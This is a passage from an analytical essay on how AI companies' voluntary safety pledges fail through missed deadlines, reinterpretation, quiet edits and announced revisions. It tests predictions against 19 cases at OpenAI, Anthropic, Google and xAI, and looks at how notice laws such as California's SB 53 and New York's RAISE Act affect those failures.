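| Yes | Much | Drift: the rule stays, but nobody adapts or enforces it as circumstances change | Missed deadline |
| No | Little | Displacement: a new rule replaces the old one | Quiet edit or announced revision |
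| No | Much | Conversion: the words stay, and people put them to a new use | Reinterpretation |

If a rule's supporters can block changes to it, opponents cannot repeal it or openly turn it to a new use. But the supporters may be unable to stop someone from adding a second rule beside it, as when a government adds vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools. They may also be unable to make anyone update the rule. For example, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by neglecting to give the growing cities more seats in parliament.

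If supporters can't block a change, the room a rule leaves for interpretation matters more. Opponents can reinterpret a loosely worded rule, but they have to replace a strict one. For example, a single line in the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and Mahoney and Thelen point out that reformers used it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s.

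Reinterpretation closely resembles conversion, which Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) describe in *Drift and conversion* as redirecting a rule toward purposes beyond its original intent. Their example is the Sherman Act, an American law against business monopolies that companies persuaded the courts to apply to labour unions. An AI developer that reads a pledge narrowly rarely has a new purpose for it, and only wants the pledge to require nothing in the case at hand.

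Drift matches missed deadlines much less closely, because drift normally needs a change in circumstances and a company can miss a deadline without one. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to alignment is quite similar. The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total whenever OpenAI buys more chips. By 2027, OpenAI could have delivered all the compute it promised and still be using only a tiny fraction of its total on alignment.

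Gallagher objected to the separate, thinner document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's SB 53. Layering describes this complaint, which fitted none of the four modes, but the theory doesn't explain the case well. It predicts layering when others can protect the old rule, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from weakening its voluntary policy, which it did about two months later.

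This problem arises whenever the theory is applied to AI companies, because a developer usually writes its own pledge and can change it without anyone's consent, so the first condition hardly varies. The exceptions are the texts that governments hold. No signatory could edit the Seoul commitments, so the theory predicts neglect there, and most of the companies that failed to publish a framework by the deadline did let the date pass without explanation. But governments have protected only the wording. No official decides what it means, so companies have been free to reinterpret it.

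Other scholars have criticised the theory more generally. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann's *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, a review of work from 2005 to 2015, lists three persistent complaints: the theory's concepts are unclear, its picture of the people who cause change is too static, and it lacks analytical power. Capoccia writes in *When do institutions “bite”?* that the two conditions capture the causes of gradual change "only incompletely", partly because they assume powerful people are deliberately undermining the rule. That assumption may not hold at an AI company, where somebody may simply have forgotten the rule.

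### When is silence cheaper than an announcement?

Mahoney and Thelen's two conditions also don't distinguish a quiet edit from an announced revision, since both replace the text. The difference is whether the company tells anyone, and a simple comparison of the disadvantages of telling and not telling helps explain that choice.

A company that announces a weaker pledge is certain to pay some cost, *C*, in criticism and lost trust. If it says nothing, it pays only if somebody notices. Let *p* be the chance of that, and let *L* be the penalty for concealment, meaning everything the company loses when outsiders discover a change that it hid. Silence is cheaper when

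*p* × *L* < *C*

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the comparison:

| Hypothetical pledge | *C* | *L* | *p* | *p* × *L* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence on an old web page | 10 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 | Silence |
| The same sentence, once a watchdog checks the page daily | 10 | 25 | 80% | 20 | Announcement |
| The best-known promise in a famous policy | 40 | 100 | 95% | 95 | Announcement |
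| An obscure promise in the same policy | 10 | 25 | 20% | 5 | Silence |

In every row the break-even chance of discovery is *C* divided by *L*, or 40%. Both *C* and *L* are four times as large for the famous promise, so its fame does not change the break-even point. Fame matters here because it makes discovery more likely.

If companies reason this way, they should be quieter about bad news than about good news. *Silent Revision*, which compares successive versions of safety frameworks, has the best evidence on this. On its strict measure, a change is silent unless the company's account of the revision identifies both the change and its direction. The study covers eight revisions for which the developer published some account. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of those that strengthened one (28 of 54).

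The gap is in the predicted direction, but the 52% for strengthenings is hard to explain by reluctance to publish bad news, because a company has nothing to lose by announcing a stronger promise. The study suggests another cause, which it calls structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster. The people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and overlook many of the individual commitments that changed. If this inattention hides weakenings as often as strengthenings, it accounts for 52 of the 70 percentage points for weakenings, and reluctance to publish bad news accounts for only about 18.

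That split is rough because the sample of strengthenings is small, and the study does not infer intent from any of its figures. Still, when companies leave changes to their safety frameworks unannounced, most of the time they may not be doing so strategically.

### What the theory predicts for AI pledges

The theory and the cost comparison together suggest four predictions:

- **Missed deadline.** A pledge will fail this way if it has a fixed date and concerns a product that everyone can see. The wording leaves little to argue about, and editing it just before the date would attract attention. Being late is also fairly cheap, because the company can still deliver.
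- **Reinterpretation.** This is likely if the pledge depends on an undefined term and the company decides what the term means. The company can then do what it wants without touching the text.
- **Quiet edit.** A pledge is most exposed to this on a web page with no public record of old versions and no particular recipient. Few people would notice the change, and there is nobody whom the company would obviously have to tell.
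- **Announced revision.** This is the likely outcome for a versioned and widely known policy when a costly trigger, the event that would make the company act on its promise, is getting close. Readers would notice a missing promise, and if the company waits, it will have to pay the cost or break its word in public.

The table below applies these predictions to 19 cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. "Well known" describes the whole document, not the individual promise. "Trigger" is how close the pledge was, when it failed, to requiring something of the company. Missed deadlines and reinterpretations are predicted only where the company had reached the trigger, because until then it cannot be late and has no use for a narrow reading. Announced revisions are predicted only where the trigger was still near. A duty that recurs with every release counts as both reached and near.

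The company also judged its own compliance in every case, so the table has no column for who judged it. These cases cannot show whether an outside judge would make a difference.

| Pledge | Due | Key term | Where the text is | Well known? | Trigger | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | No date | Clear | Own web page | No | Reached | Quiet edit | Quiet edit |
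| Google: no weapons | No date | Clear | Own web page | Yes | Unclear | Quiet edit | Quiet edit |
| Anthropic: White House list on its site | No date | Vague | Own web page | No | None | Quiet edit | Quiet edit |
| OpenAI: "safely" in its mission | No date | Vague | Yearly tax returns | No | None | No prediction | Quiet edit |
| Anthropic: define the next safety level | Before training | Clear | Versioned policy | Yes | Near | Announced revision | Quiet edit |
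| OpenAI: test fine-tuned models | Each release | Clear | Versioned policy | Yes | Recurring | Missed deadline or announced revision | Quiet edit |
| xAI: safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Clear | Government page | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline | Missed deadline |
| OpenAI: deep research card | Release | Vague | Government page | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Missed deadline |
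| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Release | Vague | Government page | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Both, in that order |
| xAI: Grok 4 card | Release | Vague | Government page | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Missed deadline |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 card | Release | Vague | Government page | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Reinterpretation |
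| Google: new tests for Deep Think | Major update | Vague | Versioned policy | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Reinterpretation |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Release | Disputed | Versioned policy | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Reinterpretation |
| xAI: honesty limit | Release | Exact number | Versioned policy | No | Reached | Missed deadline | Reinterpretation |
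| OpenAI: 20% of compute | By July 2027 | Vague | Blog post | Yes | Reached | Reinterpretation | Little delivered, no reading offered |
| Anthropic: Mythos risk discussion | Deployment, or 30 days | Vague | Versioned policy | Yes | Reached | Missed deadline or reinterpretation | Disputed |
| Anthropic: security against insiders | Release | Defined | Versioned policy | Yes | Near | Announced revision | Reinterpretation, logged |
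| Anthropic: pause without safeguards | No date | Partly defined | Versioned policy | Yes | Near | Announced revision | Announced revision |
| OpenAI: nothing above "medium" risk | Release | Clear | Versioned policy | Yes | Near | Announced revision | Announced revision |

A predicted mode occurred in 12 of the 17 cases that can be scored. The two left out are OpenAI's mission, which has no prediction, and the Mythos case, whose outcome is disputed. Random guessing among the four modes, with two guesses wherever the table has two, would be right about six times on average. But half of the 12 successes come from rows with two guesses. And the person who made the predictions already knew the cases, so a good score was likely.

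Two rows had identical codes, the same company and the same commitment wording, but different outcomes. OpenAI published the deep research card late, but argued that it did not owe one for GPT-4.1. The difference was probably whether OpenAI intended to publish a card at all. A company that doesn't plan to publish a document can't simply be late with it, so it needs a reason for not publishing.

### The cases that do not fit

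xAI's honesty limit was an exact number, but the company escaped it by arguing that the limit did not cover a coding model. Mahoney and Thelen observe that rules can never be precise enough to cover every real situation, and this case shows how little precision in one part of a pledge does for the rest. An exact number settles how much dishonesty is too much, but it doesn't settle which models the company has to measure. The prediction about undefined terms should therefore cover a pledge's scope as well as its threshold.

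This weakness is more obvious in the White House commitments, because a signatory may have to judge its rivals' models before it knows whether the commitments require it to do anything.

Exact numbers may also not last. *Silent Revision* finds that developers repeatedly remove them from thresholds when revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 rates. It later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and said when announcing the revision that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new wording lets the company decide how much acceleration counts and which period to compare it with.

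Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level is a more serious problem for the predictions. It was in a versioned policy that specialists read closely, and it had a clear trigger. Anthropic removed the general promise in October 2024, about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that raised the question. The promise to pause was no closer to its trigger when Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, about eight and a half months before disclosing, on 10 November, that it had met the AI research threshold. Yet Anthropic explained that withdrawal at length, while it did not mention the other promise until a later changelog.

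The most likely explanation is that the promise was an obscure part of a famous policy. Many people knew that Anthropic had promised to pause, but few knew when it had to finish defining ASL-4. OpenAI's requirement to test fine-tuned models was also one technical clause in a well-known framework, and it took a former employee to notice that it was gone. In the invented example above, both would belong in the row for an obscure promise in a famous policy.

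Anthropic's openly announced rewrite of February 2026 supports this explanation. *Silent Revision* counts 86 material changes in it, including additions, and finds that Anthropic's account did not identify 27 of them, even by category. One of these 27 changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards, and few readers would have noticed its absence.

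So the prediction about announced revisions probably works better for individual promises than for whole documents. The prediction fits the table better when revised this way, but it was revised after the results were known, and it is easy to call a promise obscure once a company has dropped it quietly. A fair test would measure how well known each promise was before the change, for example by counting the news articles and forum posts that had cited it.

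Google's weapons pledge matches its prediction but doesn't fit easily with the cost comparison. The pledge came out of a widely reported employee protest, so Google could expect somebody to notice its removal, and Bloomberg did. Google may have stayed silent about the removal because seven years had passed since the pledge. Capoccia argues that people who control the timing of a reform can wait until public interest has faded, which makes it harder for opponents to organise. He is writing about incumbents who resist change, but a company that wants to drop a promise has the same advantage, since it chooses the date. Google may also have cared little about being caught, since it had left the old list online.

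The computing pledge was too vague for anyone to say what OpenAI owed in a given year. OpenAI never publicly said how it interpreted the pledge, even though the vagueness should have made reinterpretation easy. A company needs an interpretation only when someone can show that it is in breach, and OpenAI's critics had no point at which they could show this because the pledge covered four years without a schedule.

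### Does the company matter more than the pledge?

A rival explanation is that the way a pledge fails depends much more on the company's habits than on the pledge's wording. On this view, xAI habitually misses deadlines and explains little, and Anthropic habitually keeps records.

*Silent Revision* found no published account of any of the four revisions xAI made to its framework between February 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. Among the companies that explain their revisions, the share of silent changes on the strict measure ranges from 57% at OpenAI to 86% at Microsoft.

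A company's habits don't seem to determine how its pledges fail, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each failed in all four ways. Anthropic quietly edited its promise about the next safety level, finished a round of evaluations three days late, narrowed the definition of an insider and openly withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI quietly removed its ban on military use, published the deep research system card late, read the White House commitments as not covering GPT-4.1 and announced that its framework would no longer track persuasion.

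Openness also varies a lot within a company. On the strict measure, 75% of the changes in one Google DeepMind revision were silent, as were 48% in the next. That 27 percentage point difference is almost as large as the 29-point difference between OpenAI and Microsoft. At Anthropic, the silent share was 56% in the October 2024 revision and 67% in the February 2026 one.

The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison because companies with very different habits signed the same text with the same deadline. Most of the signatories without a framework simply let the deadline pass, and xAI, the clearest case among the large developers, also missed it. This is consistent with the features of a pledge mattering most, but the comparison is biased toward that result because none of the companies could have edited the text.

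A pledge's features seem to influence how it fails. A company can miss a deadline only if the pledge sets one, and it has no need to reinterpret a sentence that it can delete without anyone noticing. The company's habits seem to influence how much notice it gives. For example, Anthropic logged the change when it revised its definition of an insider, while xAI relied on an exception for coding models without announcing it first.

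The effects of a pledge's features are also hard to separate from the effects of the company behind it, because the company writes the pledge. A developer that wants flexibility can choose a vague term, leave out the date and put the promise on a page with no version history. If that pledge later fails through reinterpretation, either the vague term or the company's preference for vague terms could explain the failure. Only pledges that someone else drafted, such as the government commitments, avoid this problem, and there are few of them.

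Commercial pressure is a third candidate. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Later events at Anthropic fit their prediction fairly well. But this pressure affects all the leading developers, so it is better at explaining why a pledge fails than why one company edits a page while another argues about a definition.

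### How much can nineteen cases show?

Nineteen cases are too few to separate the effects of the conditions in the table. Only two cases were purely announced revisions, and both involved a well-known safety framework, so it is impossible to tell whether the version history, the fame or the approaching trigger mattered most.

The cases also include only those that watchdogs, journalists and researchers happened to find, which probably leaves out many quiet edits. Nearly all of them are failures, so the table cannot show which features help companies keep their pledges. For example, a fixed date might lead to missed deadlines and still be the best protection available, if most companies that set one meet it.

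Some of the failures may also be less serious than they seem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal processes. The company would then still be following a practice that it no longer publicly promises.

The coding is the weakest part because anyone who codes these cases now knows how each one ended, and that knowledge affects the codes. For example, the key term in the clause about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is coded "disputed" only because OpenAI disputed it, while two outside writers thought its meaning was clear. If it were coded "clear", the prediction would be a missed deadline alone, which would be wrong, and the total of correct predictions would fall to 11 of 17.

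More coders would help, but not enough to make the coding reliable. *Silent Revision* used a written codebook and several rounds of checking, but its coders still often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. In one check, agreement on that question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. All of the second coders were language models, and the only human coder was the study's author, who had also written the codebook.

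A better test is to make predictions about pledges that are still in force. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, contains several suitable ones:

| Pledge in force | Relevant features | If it fails, the predicted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Dated, and anyone can see whether the report exists | Missed deadline |
| Delay a highly capable model while Anthropic has a "significant lead" | Undefined term, judged by Anthropic | Reinterpretation |
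| Keep the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap ambitious | Anthropic keeps past versions online and promises to report on its progress | Announced revision |

The Risk Report is the easiest to check. Anthropic published one in August 2026, so under the six-month limit the next is due by February 2027. If February passes without a report or an explanation, that would support the prediction. It would count against it if Anthropic deleted the limit without comment or counted a shorter document as a Risk Report.

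The promise to delay will be harder to score, because Anthropic could conclude that its lead is no longer significant without publishing that conclusion. Anthropic says in the policy that it will "strive to avoid" making Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. If Anthropic lowers a goal without saying so on the page, readers will be able to find the change by checking old versions, and the prediction will have failed.

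## Do rules that require notice change how pledges fail?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks. New York will do the same from 2027, and Anthropic has set similar rules for itself. These rules make it riskier to edit a framework quietly. They do much less to stop a company from interpreting a promise narrowly or from keeping it in a document that the rules don't cover.

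### What California and New York require

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, such a developer must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

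New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 30-day rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

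On the notice scale, this comes close to step 4, because the public gets the new text and a reason. It falls short of step 5 because both can arrive after the change. A developer could loosen a testing rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new rule on 31 March, and still meet the 30-day limit. Anyone who checked the model against the published framework on release day would have used the old rule.

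The laws also leave room for quiet edits within an announced revision. New York's text does not define "material", and it requires a company to justify the modification but not to list everything that changed. A company could publish a rewritten framework and explain its main themes without mentioning that it had deleted a promise.

These laws would have caught at most two of the six quiet edits described earlier. Four were in documents that the laws would not cover: OpenAI's usage policy, Google's AI Principles, a page on Anthropic's transparency hub and OpenAI's tax return. The other two were in safety frameworks, where Anthropic deleted its promise to define the next safety level and OpenAI deleted its promise to test fine-tuned models. Both companies published the new framework with a general explanation that omitted the deletion. A strict regulator might find that explanation inadequate,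 but a lenient one might accept it, and then the duty would have caught none of the six.

### Late reports and narrow readings under the same laws

The laws are stronger against missed deadlines. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The White House commitments set no date for such reports.

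New York also defines "deploy", the kind of word whose meaning companies have disputed. It means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but it would have struggled to argue that the model fell outside this definition, since paying subscribers were already using it. The definition probably also covers the access that partner companies had to Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published its system card, although Anthropic could reply that this early access was mainly a test.

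The law defines a "frontier model" by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the duty by pointing to a stronger rival. But outsiders usually don't know how much computing power a developer used. The law also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so Google could still have argued that its Deep Think upgrade was not.

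In both states it is illegal, though not a crime, for a large developer to mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that this ban covers statements about both implementing the framework and complying with it. This provision is the most relevant to reinterpretation, because a company that reads a clause too narrowly and then claims to comply may be misleading the public.

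Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A company has to meet both conditions, so sincerely believing a far-fetched reading is not enough, but vague wording makes more readings reasonable. Somebody also has to bring a case, and New York's law gives that power to the attorney general and creates no right for private parties to sue. A watchdog can still complain, as the Midas Project did when it alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated California's SB 53.

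The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue when she wrote, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

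A fine that small would give a company little extra reason to announce a change rather than stay silent. The bad publicity from breaking a law might matter more, particularly for a company that sells to governments or is about to sell shares.

### Notice in Europe and in consumer law

Gallagher writes that the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, with a version number and date. It must give the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But it has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

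Signatories to the code must explain how the text changed as well as why, which makes it harder than under the American laws to delete a promise without mentioning it. But the regulator, the AI Office, may be the only outsider who sees the change, so catching a quiet edit depends on how closely it reads what companies send.

On 13 February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a blog post subtitled "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair*, 2024). This was about a month after OpenAI quietly removed its ban on military use. The post was a warning about existing law, not a new rule.

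The FTC was concerned about companies that loosen their data practices, for example to train AI on customers' data, and disclose the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes a precedent the agency cited. About two decades earlier, it had charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data.

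The reference to consent makes the FTC's approach stricter than SB 53 in one respect. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by explaining why it weakened its framework, but a company that has already collected data under a promise may need its customers to agree before it changes the terms. Those customers are known, and they gave up their data in return for the promise. The FTC's warning would not obviously have covered OpenAI's military edit, which concerned what customers could do with the product, not what OpenAI did with their data. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described the warning as late even for data.

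| Rule | Texts it covers | Failure it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks of large developers, and reports on new models | Quiet edits to frameworks; late reports | Other documents; unlisted deletions; narrow readings of vague terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety frameworks of signatories | Quiet edits hidden from the regulator | Edits the public never sees; companies that don't sign |
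| FTC warning | Terms and privacy policies | Quiet edits that loosen data promises | Most safety pledges |

### Anthropic's rules for itself

Anthropic's own rule for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but not to justify them. The two states' laws allow 30 days for publication but require a justification. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would log all further changes both on its policy page and in the document itself.

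Nobody outside the company enforces any of this. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it promises to tell its board but says only that it "may" tell the public.

Anthropic has sometimes disclosed more than its rules required. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. Besides the late evaluations and the replaced test tasks, it admitted that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It also admitted that the tests in one domain were not designed to leave the required safety buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be below the danger threshold.

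Outsiders probably could not have found most of these problems without Anthropic's disclosure. But Anthropic published the list together with a new version of the policy that was easier to comply with, because it allowed six months between evaluations instead of three and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, including that rushed tests were worse.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap so far

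The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a better test of how notice affects pledges, because it has dated goals and a public record of their outcomes. Anthropic introduced it with version 3.0 of the RSP. Williams and Freund describe it as a list of non-binding safety goals, and thezvi saw nothing on it that seemed likely to constrain the company in an important way. But Anthropic promised to report whether it met the goals and to keep old versions online.

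Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the Roadmap's update log cover seven goals that Anthropic had finished or retired by 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Due | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; recorded on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met; recorded on 8 July |
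| Plan what work would look like under extreme security | 15 May 2026, changed to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Met, under a new name |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
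| Match outside hackers at getting past its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The record looks good, but Anthropic graded all of it itself. The last goal in the table shows why the details are useful. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had competed for rewards by trying to defeat Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days rather than weeks or months. This is strong evidence that Anthropic met the goal for biological weapons, but the original goal also focused on chemical weapons, which the published results don't mention. Readers can see this omission only because Anthropic archived the goal's full text beside the result.

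Anthropic handled the change to the extreme-security goal well. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it announced a 138-day extension to 30 September and explained that it was moving people to a broader security effort. A June copy of Anthropic's Roadmap (2026) gives the wrong new date, 15 September. Anthropic corrected the date in July and logged the correction. Without the log, the correction would have looked like a quiet extension, but readers could check it against the May entry.

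The goal about Claude's Constitution is the only clear shortfall. Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution and to test its safety arguments thoroughly. It stopped running the data checks routinely because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, and it tested its arguments less extensively than planned. Anthropic (2026) disclosed both facts and retired the goal in its update of 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, so this case counts as a partly missed deadline followed by an announced revision.

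In July, Anthropic had also reworded part of that goal. It had originally aimed to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. It now counts the 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change can delay publication, because the company may revise the constitution long before it deploys such a model. Readers could see this small loosening in the log, but the log didn't prevent it.

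A company that has to report on its goals can still stop setting them. After Anthropic retired its alignment goal, the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, although alignment is one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective. It had also decided in May not to set a new goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving.

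Anthropic has five remaining goals. It aims to automate investigations of attacks and to monitor its internal AI development comprehensively by 1 January 2027, and to finish a broad set of security improvements by July. It also plans to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 and a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

Anthropic can meet the last of these goals by publishing its reasons for deciding against a proposal, so it would miss the goal only by publishing nothing. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which gives an "early outline" of legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. If Anthropic counts the essay as the promised framework, critics can compare it with the goal's wording.

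### Why Anthropic wrote a second document

A notice rule can also change where a company puts its promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it sets tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which Anthropic calls voluntary. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had endorsed the bill. She considers its case the most important she describes because it shows a kind of failure that current laws can't address. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because it was designed to be easy to comply with.

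Anthropic explains the split in the RSP itself: it wants that policy to concentrate on its most important measures against the worst risks, and it uses separate documents where the law requires more or something different. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for dangers such as threats to human existence, whereas under New York's law a risk can qualify if it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

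This is a fair reason to have two documents, since a company that addressed every legal requirement in its main policy might end up with a long text that nobody used. But it does not explain why the legal document contains so little, since Anthropic could have copied its existing safeguards into that document.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework, though, the law did not require Anthropic to justify the change. Anthropic explained its decision anyway, but another company that wanted to weaken a voluntary policy might not.

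An attorney general could try to close this gap. The New York State Senate text defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which also describes the RSP fairly well. The ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim about its voluntary policy could break the law.

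### Do penalties discourage precise promises?

Anthropic may have had good reasons for its second document, but the laws would still encourage thin frameworks, because a developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. If it promises to test every model within 30 days, anyone can tell when it is late, whereas a violation is much harder to prove if it promises to test models "as appropriate". The law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public but also riskier for the company to make.

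Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices for years, raised a similar concern when somebody proposed a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety. He warned that it would discourage companies from making substantial promises that outsiders could check. He thought a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

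Another participant suggested a scorecard that would rank a company with no promise below one that had promised something, and both below a company that was doing it. This would help, because making no promise would no longer be the safest choice. Stein-Perlman agreed this was progress, but he thought nearly all the commitments were too vague for the scorecard to be worth much. He was more worried that companies would comply with weak policies while behaving unsafely.

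Promises that companies decided not to make are hard to count, but there are signs of the effect he described. Karnofsky has written that he would have designed a less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to condemn later changes, and Google DeepMind removed a numerical value from its threshold for AI research. Neither example shows that criticism or the law was the cause, since companies also have technical reasons to avoid precise thresholds.

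Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring certain promises from all developers. For example, a developer gains nothing by being vague about when it will publish its transparency report, because the law sets the date. Gallagher argues more broadly that minimum standards for what a framework must contain are rare, weak or underspecified.

### Has notice reduced failures or only changed them?

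Of the 19 cases compared earlier, four date from after SB 53 took effect. Two were reinterpretations, one was an announced revision, and one, over the Mythos risk discussion, is disputed. None was a quiet edit, although there were six before 2026. This pattern is consistent with notice rules leading companies to argue about what their pledges mean instead of changing them silently.

But the law can't be the main explanation. It would not have covered four of the six earlier edits, so it gives companies no new reason to avoid edits like those. Some quiet edits from 2026 may also still be undiscovered, since critics took about seven months to notice that Anthropic had dropped its promise about the next safety level.

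There is also evidence that companies continued to revise their pledges without disclosing every change. *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite left out many of the changes, and that xAI published no account of its revisions, the last of which came after SB 53 took effect. That last revision would breach the law if it was material and xAI did not publish a justification within the 30 days allowed.

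Medicine has a longer record with notice rules. The reporting standards for clinical trials in effect require researchers to declare changes, but nobody routinely checked whether they did, and most of the trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined had undeclared changes. Unlike those standards, SB 53 and the RAISE Act carry legal penalties, but they too lack routine checks on compliance.

A better test would count the unexplained changes in each company's safety framework, which the laws cover, and in its usage policy, which they don't, before and after January 2026. If unexplained changes became rarer only in the frameworks, the laws would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to count the precise promises in each version, because a framework that had none left to break would look like a success.
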